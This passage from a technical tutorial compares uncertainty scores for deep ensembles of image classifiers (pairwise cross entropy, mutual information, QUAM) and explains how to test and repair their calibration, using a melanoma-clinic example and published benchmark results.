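The accuracy-rejection area also depends on how accurate the predictor is before any inputs are rejected. You can use it to compare two uncertainty scores for the same predictor, but if the predictors differ, a better area may just reflect more accurate predictions.

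### The ImageNet comparison

Schweighofer and colleagues, who proposed the pairwise score in 2023, tested it on ImageNet. Their full deep ensemble combined ten pretrained EfficientNet networks, each with a different architecture. Two of the tests used deliberately difficult image collections. Standard classifiers confidently assign the images in ImageNet-O to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although the objects shown belong to none of them. ImageNet-A contains images of objects that do belong to those classes but that standard classifiers confidently get wrong.

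The first tests measured how well each score separated 2,000 ImageNet-O photographs from 2,000 ordinary ones, and 7,000 ImageNet-A photographs from 7,000 ordinary ones. Two further tests measured how well each score identified wrong predictions on 7,000 ordinary photographs. Schweighofer and colleagues repeated every test with three random draws of ordinary photographs. The last row of the table gives areas under accuracy-rejection curves, and the other rows give AUROCs.

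| Test | Entropy of the average | Pairwise cross entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information | Pairwise KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.696 | 0.717 | 0.718 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.879 | 0.890 | 0.880 |
| Wrong predictions | 0.879 | 0.869 | 0.883 | 0.808 | 0.795 |
| Answering only certain cases | 0.968 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.950 |

The first two rows are the main evidence for the paper's claim that the pairwise total is better for deep ensembles. The gain on ImageNet-O is 0.006, so among 1,000 random pairs of an ImageNet-O photograph and an ordinary one, the pairwise score orders about six more pairs correctly. Each figure varied by about 0.005 across the three draws. The gap between the scores may vary less, because both were computed on the same photographs, but the paper doesn't report how much it varied. The draws also don't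 show what would happen with a different set of ten networks.

The paper's appendix reports results on ordinary photographs, which are closer to what most systems handle in practice. On these, the pairwise total performed worse than the entropy of the average prediction. The mean entropy of the members, which ignores disagreement, performed better than both.

The two disagreement measures scored almost the same on ImageNet-O, but on ImageNet-A the pairwise KL divergence scored 0.880 and mutual information scored 0.890. That gap is larger than either of the gains for the pairwise total, and the reported spread was only 0.002. Pairwise KL divergence, the larger disagreement term, was therefore worse by itself at ranking the ImageNet-A photographs, even though it improved the total.

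The pairwise KL divergence had its biggest successes with ensembles that need less compute. With ten last layers on one shared network, it reached 0.813 on ImageNet-A, compared with 0.694 for mutual information. But both measures of total uncertainty reached 0.819 with the same ensemble, so either would still have been a better choice there than disagreement alone.

### Answering only the certain cases

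The later study by Schweighofer and colleagues is a better guide to ordinary deep ensembles. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on each of four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet. They then measured each ensemble's accuracy on its most certain predictions, varying the share kept from half to all of the test images. The table shows the areas under these accuracy-rejection curves in percent, averaged over the four collections and five runs.

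| Deployed predictor | One-sided score | Entropy of the average | Pairwise cross entropy | Mutual information | Pairwise KL divergence | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed network | 88.24 | 88.12 | 88.22 | 88.12 | 87.85 | 79.67 |
| Averaged prediction | 89.46 | 90.23 | 90.30 | 90.07 | 89.78 | 83.02 |
| Random member | 87.96 | 88.79 | 88.90 | 88.75 | 88.48 | 80.53 |

(The caption of the original table labels the winners for the averaged and random predictors as epistemic measures. Its columns and the paper's text show that they are totals.)

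Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that the score should match the predictor. The results support this for the averaged prediction, where the one-sided score is 0.84 points worse than the pairwise score. For a fixed network, the choice between the two hardly matters, because the pairwise score is only 0.02 points behind the one-sided score. A fixed network does benefit from using the other members' predictions, since its own entropy reaches only 87.50.

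For the averaged prediction, sorting by the pairwise cross entropy scores 0.07 points higher than sorting by the entropy of the average, and each figure varied by 0.05 across runs. Sorting by the pairwise cross entropy scores 7.28 points higher than random order, which gives the predictor's accuracy, so the choice between the two measures accounts for about 1% of the gain.

We would expect a near tie, since the two totals rank familiar inputs similarly. On the CIFAR-10 test images, Schweighofer and colleagues found high rank correlations among all the totals for the averaged and random predictors.

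#### Ensembles built around one network

Matching the score to the predictor didn't help when the members were variations on a single trained network. Schweighofer and colleagues tried Monte Carlo dropout and the *Laplace approximation*, which draws new weights (here, only the last layer's) from a bell-shaped distribution around the trained ones. Scores that took the original network as the predictor did best, even when the system deployed the averaged prediction. The one-sided score reached 87.35 with dropout and 87.44 with the Laplace approximation, compared with 86.81 and 87.00 for the pairwise score.

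They attribute this to such methods exploring only the surroundings of the original network, so that its own prediction carries most of the information. In both cases, the original network's entropy alone also beat the pairwise score. The differences are several times larger than the 0.07 points between the totals for deep ensembles, so how a team builds its ensemble matters more here than which total it picks.

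#### Using only the two leading classes

A system that answers or abstains needs to know whether its top class is right, and disagreement over a class with almost no chance of winning may not matter. Gillis and colleagues therefore base their score on the two classes with the highest averaged probabilities, p̄₁ and p̄₂. They divide the gap between them by the sum of the members' standard deviations for those classes:

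r = (p̄₁ − p̄₂)/(s₁ + s₂), score = 1 − (1 − e^(−r)) p̄₁.

At input C, r is 0.5/0.424 = 1.18 and the score is 0.481. The score falls as the gap widens and rises as the members spread out. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the score ranked images almost exactly as measures that use every class did, with rank correlations above 0.985. The correlation with pairwise measures was lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and Gillis and colleagues regard this lower correlation as an advantage.

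The score loses the distinction that motivated pairwise comparison. The members are each uncertain at input A and contradict each other at input B, but both inputs have a gap of zero, so both get the maximum score of 1. That is fine for deciding whether to abstain, but not for finding out why the system abstained.

### Unfamiliar and damaged images

Schweighofer and colleagues tested how well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs. For each of four training collections, they used the scores to separate its test images from those of the other three and from LSUN, a collection of scenes, which gave 16 pairings. The entropy of the average and the pairwise cross entropy did best overall. A pure disagreement measure came first in only one pairing, Tiny-ImageNet against house numbers, even though nothing in training forced the members to agree on unfamiliar inputs. With two other network architectures,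 the mean member entropy did best.

The result was different for moderately corrupted images. Schweighofer and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, at five levels of severity, to CIFAR-10 test images. At intermediate levels, disagreement measures were better than measures of total uncertainty at distinguishing corrupted images from clean ones. This advantage disappeared at the highest level.

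Kotelevskii and Panov found the same pattern with their 20-member ensembles. Their figures average several versions of each measure. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were:

| Test images | Members' own uncertainty | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred CIFAR-100 | 0.714 | 0.776 | 0.742 |
| House numbers | 0.849 | 0.740 | 0.846 |

Kotelevskii and Panov point out that a blurred image of a dog still has a correct label, so it makes sense to ask how far the ensemble members are from the right probabilities. A classifier of cats and dogs has no right probabilities for a pigeon, so the differences between members don't estimate anything well defined. Kotelevskii and Panov call total uncertainty a safe choice when nobody knows what kind of input will arrive. They also found that the method of approximating the true probabilities was not always crucial.

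Disagreement beat the totals on ImageNet-O, even though its objects are also outside the training classes. The likely reason is that ImageNet-O contains images selected because classifiers are confident on them. This selection removes much of the signal in the members' own entropy, which leaves disagreement as the better indicator.

Experiments with deliberate attacks support this reading. Schweighofer and colleagues altered images to fool one network in their ensemble. After a one-step attack, measures of total uncertainty were best at detecting the altered images. A stronger attack, which adjusts the image repeatedly, made the fooled network more confident than it was on the originals, so its own entropy detected the altered images worse than guessing would. Disagreement measures did best. A security team that expects confident mistakes therefore has a reason to track disagreement separately,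 though an attacker who knows about the ensemble could try to fool all its members.

### Choosing examples to label

Researchers first developed measures of disagreement for active learning, so they should work best there. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five small networks. On MNIST (handwritten digits), they began with 20 labelled images and added the five highest-scoring images in each round. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), they began with 1,000 and added 15 per round.

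On the digits, the pairwise KL divergence and the reverse mutual information did worst of all the scores. Mutual information did well, but so did both totals and the mean member entropy. Random selection did better than every score until the training set reached about 100 images. On the clothing, all the disagreement measures did worse than the entropy of the average and the mean member entropy. Beyond about 1,500 labelled images, the disagreement measures were also slightly worse than random selection.

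Schweighofer and colleagues suspect that very few training images constrain the networks too little for their uncertainty to be informative. That fits the results from the early rounds on the digits but not those from the later rounds on the clothing. The KL divergence's sensitivity to tiny probabilities may also contribute. With five members, one network's extreme confidence can move an image to the top of the list, so that image is labeled next because of a quirk in a single network.

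Mutual information is still the sensible first choice on noisy data. These results don't refute the case Houlsby and colleagues made for it there, because the digit and clothing datasets have few ambiguous labels and therefore little noise to distort the entropy. The pairwise KL divergence did worse than mutual information and has no offsetting advantage.

### Searching for a model that contradicts

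A deep ensemble can only reveal disagreement that its training runs happen to produce. Schweighofer and colleagues, in their paper on adversarial models, go looking for it. Their method, QUAM, takes one deployed network and one test input and searches for other weights that fit the training data about as well but give a different prediction at that input. In symbols, it looks for the change δ to the weights w that maximizes

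D(p_w, p_{w+δ}), subject to log p(w | D) − log p(w + δ | D) ≤ γ,

where D(·, ·) is a divergence between the two predictions at the test input, p(w | D) is the posterior given the training data, and γ is the permitted loss of plausibility. In practice, the search works as follows:

1. Start from the deployed network and pick a class.
2. Adjust the weights to make that class more probable at the test input, with a penalty if the training loss rises more than a set amount above the original network's.
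3. Increase the penalty over several rounds, so that the contradicting model also has to fit the data.
4. Repeat for the other classes. Without a separate target for each search, the searches tended to end at similar models.
5. Average the KL divergences from the deployed prediction to those of the models found along the way, giving more weight to models with a lower training loss.

The result estimates the disagreement part of the one-sided score. On ImageNet, Schweighofer and colleagues changed only the last layer. They compared this estimate with the disagreement part computed from the ten-network ensemble and with the deployed network's entropy.

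| Test | Deployed network's entropy | Deep ensemble, disagreement | QUAM, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 0.626 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.792 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Wrong predictions | 0.867 | 0.780 | 0.904 |
| Answering only certain cases | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.969 |

These gaps are much larger than those between the pairwise and standard totals. The gain over the ensemble on wrong predictions overstates QUAM's advantage, because disagreement alone is a weak score for that task. The deployed network's entropy is the fairer benchmark, and QUAM still improves on it by 0.037.

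QUAM needs a separate search for each test input, by default with one run per class, which takes too much computation for a busy service. The computation is easier to justify for a small number of important cases. Training one extra ensemble member took more computation than running QUAM on all of ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A. QUAM also works on a network obtained from someone else, if its weights and suitable training data are available.

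The score depends on the permitted rise in training loss and on how steeply the weights favour well-fitting models. If these settings are loose, the search will find models that disagree on almost any input. Because the search selects models for disagreeing, weighting them equally, as in an ordinary ensemble, would greatly exaggerate the uncertainty.

### Disagreement alone in a review queue

*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, November 2026) compares sorting a review queue of suspected deepfake videos by mutual information with sorting it by the entropy of the averaged prediction. Reviewers can open only a small share of what automated detectors process, so they need the detectors' errors at the front of the queue. The entropy of the averaged prediction already includes the mutual information, so the comparison tests whether disagreement is better at putting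 errors first when used on its own.

In 40 simulated settings, with ensembles of 3 to 50 members, reviewers who checked the 10% of cases with the most disagreement found 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than those who checked the 10% with the highest entropy. Bernardino and Aparicio also derived a score from the simulation's own probability model, which uses both the members' average and their spread. Reviewers using that score found at most 3.7 percentage points more of the errors than those using entropy.

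Each simulated detector's logit is the sum of the correct signal, an ambiguity shared by all detectors, and noise specific to that detector. Averaging cancels much of the detector-specific noise but none of the shared ambiguity, which causes most of the remaining errors. Disagreement mainly reflects the noise that averaging cancels.

Bernardino and Aparicio prove a limit on what the spread can add. In their model, the private noise has variance τ₀² on ordinary cases and a higher variance, τ₁², on unusual ones, while the shared ambiguity has variance s². If the ensemble decides by its mean logit, then for a given distance from the decision boundary, knowing the spread changes the probability of error by at most

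0.23(τ₁² − τ₀²)/(M s²).

With τ₀ = 0.3, τ₁ = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the limit is 0.22 for three members and 0.013 for fifty. Extra members make it easier to recognize an unusual case, but the information is worth less and less for finding errors. (The simulations average probabilities instead of logits, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them.)

The study used no trained detector, and its simulation favours entropy. Most simulated errors occur when the shared ambiguity pushes a case just over the decision boundary, where the averaged prediction is close to even and its entropy is high. Real detectors may be confidently wrong about a new kind of forgery, and entropy would then rank those errors near the back of the queue. The study also didn't test the pairwise scores. When members differ little, the pairwise KL divergence is about twice the mutual information, so on its own it would probably do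 about as badly as mutual information did. The pairwise cross entropy also includes the mean member entropy, so the result doesn't count against it.

### What should decide the choice

Differences of 0.07 percentage points in accuracy or 0.006 in AUROC should not determine which score to use. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 labelled photographs and accepts its ensemble's predictions for 8,000 of them. An improvement of 0.07 percentage points means about six fewer errors. If changing the score sends 21 of the old errors to the doctor but lets 15 others through, the net gain of six is no larger than the variation expected by chance, about √(21 + 15) = 6. The difference could easily change sign with another clinic's patients or next year's networks.

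Other decisions have much larger effects. In the ten-network study, switching from one fixed network to the averaged prediction raised accuracy from 79.67% to 83.02% without using any uncertainty score. A team that already runs ten networks to check one of them is usually better off deploying their average. Using total uncertainty instead of disagreement alone raised AUROC by about 0.1 for CIFAR-100 networks shown house numbers.

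Of the two totals, the entropy of the average is a reasonable default for a system that deploys the average. It has an upper limit and estimates the loss of the deployed prediction, and the pairwise score does not reliably rank inputs better. Computing both takes little extra work, and inputs that rank much higher by the pairwise score are worth checking, because on them some member gives almost no probability to an outcome that is likely under another. The table gives starting points, which a team should then compare on its own labelled cases, at the share of inputs it can review.

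| Task | Deployed predictor | First score to try | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending doubtful cases to a person | Averaged prediction | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Does not separate undecided members from opposed ones |
| Sending doubtful cases to a person | Random member | Pairwise cross entropy | One member's tiny probability can dominate |
| Sending doubtful cases to a person | One fixed network from a deep ensemble | One-sided score | Can miss overconfidence when the alternatives are undecided |
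| Sending doubtful cases to a person | Network with dropout or Laplace variants | One-sided score of the original network | The variants may add little to the network's own entropy |
| Detecting inputs of an unknown kind | Averaged prediction | Entropy of the averaged prediction or pairwise cross entropy | Misses inputs on which all members are confident |
| Detecting mild corruption or inputs chosen to fool a network | Averaged prediction | Mutual information | Weak on inputs that fit none of the classes |
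| Choosing examples to label, few ambiguous labels | Averaged prediction | Entropy of the averaged prediction, with random selection as a check | Wastes labels on noisy inputs |
| Choosing examples to label, many ambiguous labels | Averaged prediction | Mutual information | Can do worse than random selection |
| Checking a few high-stakes predictions | One given network | QUAM | Needs a new search for every input, and its settings affect the result |
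| Comparing a new model with its predecessor | New model | Cross entropy from the new model to the old one | A high score does not show which model is wrong |

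## Checking whether the score is calibrated

A disagreement score can rank cases well for review even if its values are poorly calibrated. *TACK* (2026), a study of molecules that make cells break down chosen proteins, found that its ensembles' numerical predictions tended to vary more where their errors were larger. Yet for one ensemble, only 21.3% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68.3% implied by a normal distribution. A clinic has to compare pairwise scores with known diagnoses before it can use a score of 0.633 to judge how reliable its classifiers are.

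### What the score predicts

The pairwise score is an expected loss, so it is calibrated if it matches the loss that follows. The loss in question is the *mean member log loss*: minus the log of the probability that a member gave to the true label, averaged over members. With L(y) again standing for the members' mean log probability of class y, the loss for a case with label y is −L(y). If t is the true distribution of labels at an input, then

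expected member log loss = −Σ_y t(y) L(y).

The shortcut formula gives the score as −Σ_y p̄(y) L(y), where p̄ is the averaged prediction. The two are equal if labels follow the averaged prediction, because t and p̄ are then the same. Otherwise they differ by

expected member log loss − score = Σ_y (p̄(y) − t(y)) L(y).

This identity belongs to the version of the score that includes self-pairs.

Suppose the clinic sees many copies of input C, the mole for which its classifiers predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The averaged prediction is a 75% chance of melanoma. The table shows what happens if the actual share of melanomas is 95%, 75% or 55%.

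| | 95% melanoma | 75% melanoma | 55% melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise score | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Mean member log loss | 0.373 | 0.633 | 0.894 |
| **Loss minus score** | **−0.260** | **0** | **0.260** |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Log loss of the averaged prediction | 0.343 | 0.562 | 0.782 |
| **Loss minus entropy** | **−0.220** | **0** | **0.220** |

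At 55%, the mean member log loss is 0.55 × 0.308 + 0.45 × 1.609 = 0.894, so the score is too low by 0.260 nats.

The last three rows compare the entropy of the averaged prediction with its own log loss. This is a separate check for a clinic that acts on the averaged prediction, and passing either check doesn't guarantee passing the other. *Evaluating model ensembles* also distinguishes the loss of a randomly chosen member from the loss of the averaged prediction, and describes the second as the more reasonable evaluation.

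A match on average doesn't show that the score is right for each mole. If half of the copies of input C come from a group with a 95% melanoma rate and half from a group with a 55% rate, the mean loss is (0.373 + 0.894)/2 = 0.633, as predicted, but the score is wrong by 0.260 nats for each of those moles. The clinic can discover the error only if it finds something that separates the two groups, such as the patient's age.

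If labels follow the average of an unlimited number of training runs, rather than the average of the clinic's few, the score should match the loss only when self-pairs are left out. In a small ensemble, a positive gap of about the pairwise KL divergence divided by M − 1 may therefore come from the self-pairs rather than from any fault in the members.

### The binned test

Exact copies of an input rarely occur, so a practical test groups inputs with similar scores.

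1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training the members or tuning the ensemble.
2. For each example, compute the pairwise score and the mean member log loss on the true label.
3. Sort the examples by score and cut the list into bins of equal size, such as ten bins of 200.
4. In each bin, subtract the mean score from the mean loss. A positive gap means that the members did worse than the score predicted.
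5. Average the gaps over the bins twice, once with their signs and once without.
6. Draw a new sample of the same size from the examples, with replacement, and repeat steps 3 to 5. Do this a thousand times or more and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This is a *bootstrap* interval.

If some patients contributed several photographs, step 6 should draw whole patients, because photographs of the same person are not independent evidence.

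If one bin contains 200 copies of input C and 110 of them are melanomas, the gap is 0.260, with a bootstrap interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.35, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 150 melanomas the gap would be zero, but the interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.08, so a modest calibration error could go undetected even with 200 cases.

The signed average shows whether the score is too high or too low overall, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The absolute average avoids this, but in practice it never reaches zero. For bins of 200 copies of input C, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of about 0.03 nats in a perfectly calibrated ensemble. To estimate the gap expected from chance on real data, the clinic can replace the true labels with labels drawn at random from the averaged predictions, rerun the test, repeat this many times, and compare the resulting absolute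 gaps with the observed one.

Any such test can easily miss rare, large errors. The pale melanomas that all the clinic's classifiers mistook for harmless moles had a score of 0.098 and an expected log loss of 3.523. If they make up one photograph in a hundred in the lowest bin, and the score is right for the rest, the gap in that bin is only 0.034 nats. Grouping the same examples by pigment, hospital or type of camera could reveal these errors.

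*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) turns the idea of checking many groups into a method. *Multicalibration* requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. The paper proves that an algorithm can use multicalibration to learn a predictor that accurately estimates its own expected loss for every loss function in a broad class. The theorem covers only bounded losses, so it does not apply directly to log loss. But a clinic can borrow the approach by training a second model to predict the gap between loss and score from the photograph and the patient's records. If that model can predict the gap on new cases, the score is miscalibrated, and the clinic can identify where.

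### Why expected calibration error is not enough

Most papers report *expected calibration error* (ECE) instead. To compute it, you group inputs by the probability of the predicted class, find the absolute difference between the average probability and the share of correct predictions in each group, and average these differences. The ECE is zero if predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

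Applied to the averaged prediction, ECE discards exactly what the pairwise score adds. Consider a test set in which half of the moles get the same prediction from both classifiers and the other half get very different predictions:

| | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | (0.75, 0.25) twice | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) |
| Averaged prediction | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) |
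| Actual melanoma rate | 95% | 55% |
| Pairwise score | 0.562 | 0.921 |
| Mean member log loss | 0.343 | 1.385 |
| Loss minus score | −0.220 | 0.464 |

The average prediction is a 75% chance of melanoma for every mole, and 75% of the moles are melanomas, so the ECE is zero. The average prediction's log loss also matches its entropy over the whole set. But the pairwise score is too high for half of the moles and much too low for the other half. The binned test would detect both errors because the two kinds of mole have different scores.

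A team should run both checks, because the binned test can also miss errors that ECE can catch. At input B, the members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so the mean log probability is the same for both classes. The mean member log loss is therefore 1.204 whatever the diagnosis, and the score is also 1.204. If 90% of such moles were melanomas, the binned test would still show a perfect match, even though the averaged prediction of 50% would be badly wrong.

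ECE has faults even for its intended purpose. Gillis and Trappenberg note that it is sensitive to the size of the bins. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that it is sensitive to small test sets. They also report the Brier score, which needs no bins and takes every class into account. The test for the pairwise score also uses bins, so it is worth repeating with a different number of them.

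### Estimating the error rate from disagreement

The match between score and loss has a counterpart for hard labels, where each model predicts only a class, without a probability. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same data and counted how often the two runs predicted different classes for new, unlabelled images. This disagreement rate was close to the test error, the share of images a run misclassifies.

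They prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. With two classes, if a fraction q of the runs predict class 0 for an input, two random runs disagree on it with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). If the ensemble is calibrated, a fraction q of all inputs with this value of q belong to class 0. A random run gets those wrong with probability 1 − q and the others wrong with probability q, so the error rate on these inputs is also 2q(1 − q). Since this holds for every q, the overall rates are equal.

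With more than two classes, the proof requires only *class-aggregated calibration*. This means that, for any probability q, if we pool across classes all the input-class pairs to which the ensemble gives probability q, the class is the true label in a fraction q of them. The difference between disagreement and test error is at most the average departure from this condition, which Jiang and colleagues call the class-aggregated calibration error.

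The equality resembles the one for the pairwise score because both come from the same calculation. The difference is that the surprisal −log p is replaced with 1 − p, which is also zero for a certain event. For hard labels, the average over pairs then becomes the disagreement rate, and the mean member loss becomes the test error. Averaging the predictions before computing the loss gives the same result as averaging the losses afterward with this penalty, but not with log loss, so there are two totals to check in nats.

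#### The experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested several network types on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, averaged over 100 networks. The last column is the theorem's limit in percentage points.

| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement | Difference (points) | Limit from calibration error (points) |
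|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 | 10.1 |

The last two rows are closest to a deep ensemble, whose members share their training data. In those rows, the disagreement was about a tenth lower than the error rate. In other comparisons of networks with shared data, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. This fits Jain and Bates's finding that members with shared data miss the part of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of dataset.

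The match also held, though less closely, when networks were trained on only 2,000 images. Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one style of image from PACS and tested them on the others. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error in all but three combinations: training on photographs and testing on cartoons, training on photographs and testing on sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

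Two cautions apply to using disagreement to estimate errors at the clinic. First, disagreement matches the error rate only on average over the whole test set. On many images the runs disagree more often than they err, and on many others less often. Second, the theorem explains only part of the match. An ensemble of two runs was very poorly calibrated, with a class-aggregated calibration error above 0.42, yet the disagreement between a single pair of runs was still close to the test error. Jiang and colleagues say they cannot fully explain this.

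#### The objection that the argument is circular

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gives a much shorter proof, which shows that little of the result is specific to disagreement. The average disagreement rate equals 1 − Σ_y p̄(y)², where p̄(y) is the share of runs that predict class y. This is the expected error rate when the predicted class and the true class are both drawn independently from p̄. Any single model that outputs probabilities has such a *predicted error*, and the theorem applies to it too. For an ensemble, this quantity measures total uncertainty and does not isolate the part that comes from disagreement between members.

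Their main objection is that the argument is circular. Disagreement predicts the error if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, but checking calibration requires labels for that data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but think calibration is a fair assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They started with the images that had the lowest predicted error and gradually added the rest. All three calibration errors they measured, including ECE, grew as images with more disagreement were added, even on CIFAR-10. The errors were larger on CINIC-10. Ensembles tested on ImageNet and PACS showed the same pattern.

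That weakens the theorem for the moles that divide the classifiers, where the clinic most needs an error estimate. But in the same experiments, the gap between the actual and the predicted error levelled off while the calibration errors kept growing, and the actual error rose almost in a straight line with the predicted one. Disagreement tracked errors more closely than the theory can explain. It would be unwise to rely on this for a new kind of data without labels, but it does make the predicted error a reasonable early warning.

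#### The version in nats

Kirsch and Gal also show that, under the same kind of calibration, the averaged prediction's mean log loss equals its mean entropy. This is the second check in the table for input C, applied to a whole dataset. They prove that the difference between the two is at most a calibration error multiplied by the largest possible surprisal. A single class with a probability near zero makes this bound too large to be useful.

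Their equality applies to the entropy of the averaged prediction, not to the pairwise cross entropy. It holds if labels follow the averaged prediction among all inputs that share that prediction. The agreeing and disagreeing classifiers in the ECE example meet this condition, but the pairwise score was still wrong for both groups. The pairwise score is guaranteed to match the loss only if labels also follow the averaged prediction among inputs that share the same mean log probabilities.

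For input C, both classifiers predict melanoma, so the hard-label version finds no disagreement and gives a predicted error of zero. If 25% of the moles are harmless, the test error is 25%. The pairwise score of 0.633 is exactly right for the same moles because it uses the classifiers' probabilities instead of only their labels.

### Temperature scaling

If the score fails the test, the usual first repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's logits by a positive number T before the softmax step. A T above 1 makes predictions less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. T is usually chosen to minimise log loss on held-out labels.

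*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* compares three ways of applying it to an ensemble:

- Individual scaling fits a separate temperature for each member, using that member's own log loss, and then averages the predictions.
- Joint scaling applies one shared temperature to all members before averaging and chooses it to minimise the log loss of the average.
- Pooling first averages the predictions and then applies a temperature to the result.

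Pooling never changes which class the ensemble ranks highest, while the other two methods can. It can correct the entropy of the averaged prediction, but it doesn't change the members' own predictions, so the pairwise score computed from them stays as wrong as before.

Scaling each member individually makes the pairwise score too high on average. When T minimises a network's log loss on the tuning data, the network's mean log loss on that data equals its mean entropy. (The slope of the loss with respect to 1/T is the average logit under the network's predicted distribution minus the average logit of the true class. Setting it to zero makes the two means equal.) If every member satisfies this on the same data, the mean member log loss equals the mean member entropy. The pairwise score is that entropy plus the pairwise KL divergence, so on average it exceeds the loss by the divergence. If the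 dataset averages equalled the values for input C, the score would be 0.633 and the loss 0.499.

The members and the pairwise score therefore can't both be calibrated unless the members agree. When calibrated members disagree, their averaged prediction is also underconfident, because its log loss is at most their mean log loss while its entropy is at least their mean entropy. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* cites Wu and Gales (2021), who found this underconfidence in practice. In the paper's own tests with four networks on CIFAR-10, scaling each network individually improved the members' ECE but made the ensemble's worse.

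Joint scaling did better overall, though the gains were often modest. It improved ECE for ensembles that classified images, news articles and types of forest cover, but could worsen it for ensembles that classified chemical compounds. Pooling performed about as well as joint scaling. Setting aside 1% to 5% of the data for tuning usually worked best, because a larger share left too little for training. Temperature scaling did not significantly improve ensembles further if their training had ended when the whole ensemble's loss stopped improving.

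A team that relies on the pairwise score can calibrate it directly, which none of these methods does, by searching for the shared temperature at which the mean score equals the mean member log loss on the tuning data. Because the two averages then match on that data by construction, the binned test has to use other examples.

Such a repair can also remove the disagreement. Suppose all the tuning examples are copies of input C and 55% are melanomas. A temperature of about 6.5 makes the score match the loss, at 0.691. It turns the predictions into (0.584, 0.416) and (0.516, 0.484), and the pairwise KL divergence falls from 0.134 to 0.005. The classifiers now look as if they agree, although the labels gave no evidence that their disagreement was unfounded. A system that uses disagreement to find unusual inputs should keep a copy of the unscaled predictions.

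### When the data change

Temperature scaling can work very well when the tuning and test data come from the same source. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) applied it to classifiers of cervical cell samples. ECE fell from 0.073–0.084 to 0.004–0.008, and log loss fell by about two-thirds. Both the ensembles and the best single network benefited. Because the tuning and test images came from the same collection, the result doesn't show how the classifiers would perform at another laboratory.

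Roschewitz and colleagues studied that harder case. They trained 420 networks for eight image tasks and tested them on data that differed from the training data in realistic ways, such as mammograms from new scanners, tissue samples with different staining and images from wildlife cameras in new places. They built ensembles of three networks and tuned each temperature on data like the training data.

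Scaling after averaging gave a lower ECE on familiar data for five of the eight tasks, but scaling each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on the changed data. The underconfidence described above is a likely explanation, because networks tend to be overconfident on changed data and an ensemble that starts out underconfident can offset some of that.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that mixing a few unrelated images into the tuning data made single networks better calibrated on changed data, but often made ensembles worse calibrated. Ensembles were still better calibrated than their members on changed data, whichever method the researchers used. Ensembles of networks that had started from large pretrained models gave the best results overall.

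These studies measured ECE or the loss of the averaged prediction, not the pairwise score. Scaling members individually makes the pairwise score too high on familiar data, and changed data may then raise the loss by more or less than that excess, so it is hard to predict whether the score will end up too high or too low. Gillis and Trappenberg warn more generally that good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence of good calibration after a change. When the clinic buys a new camera, it can rerun the binned test on a sample of newly diagnosed moles. For copies of input C, 100 cases would be enough to detect a gap of 0.260 nats, about four times the standard error.

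### Testing the disagreement part

The binned test can check the total uncertainty but not how the score divides it between the members' own uncertainty and their disagreement, because the labels don't show how much came from each source.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) uses X-rays of injured bones to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast. Every scan with that prediction may be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly show a need for a cast and half clearly show no need, with the model unable to tell them apart. Both cases produce the same even mixture of labels if each scan is labeled once. Collecting two independent labels per scan distinguishes the cases, because the labels conflict half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

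The same test works for many copies of input C. In each row of the table, 75% of the moles are melanomas, so the mean member log loss is 0.633 and the binned test shows no miscalibration.

| True probability of melanoma | Chance that two labels agree | Mean entropy of the true distributions | Mutual information among them |
|---|---|---|---|
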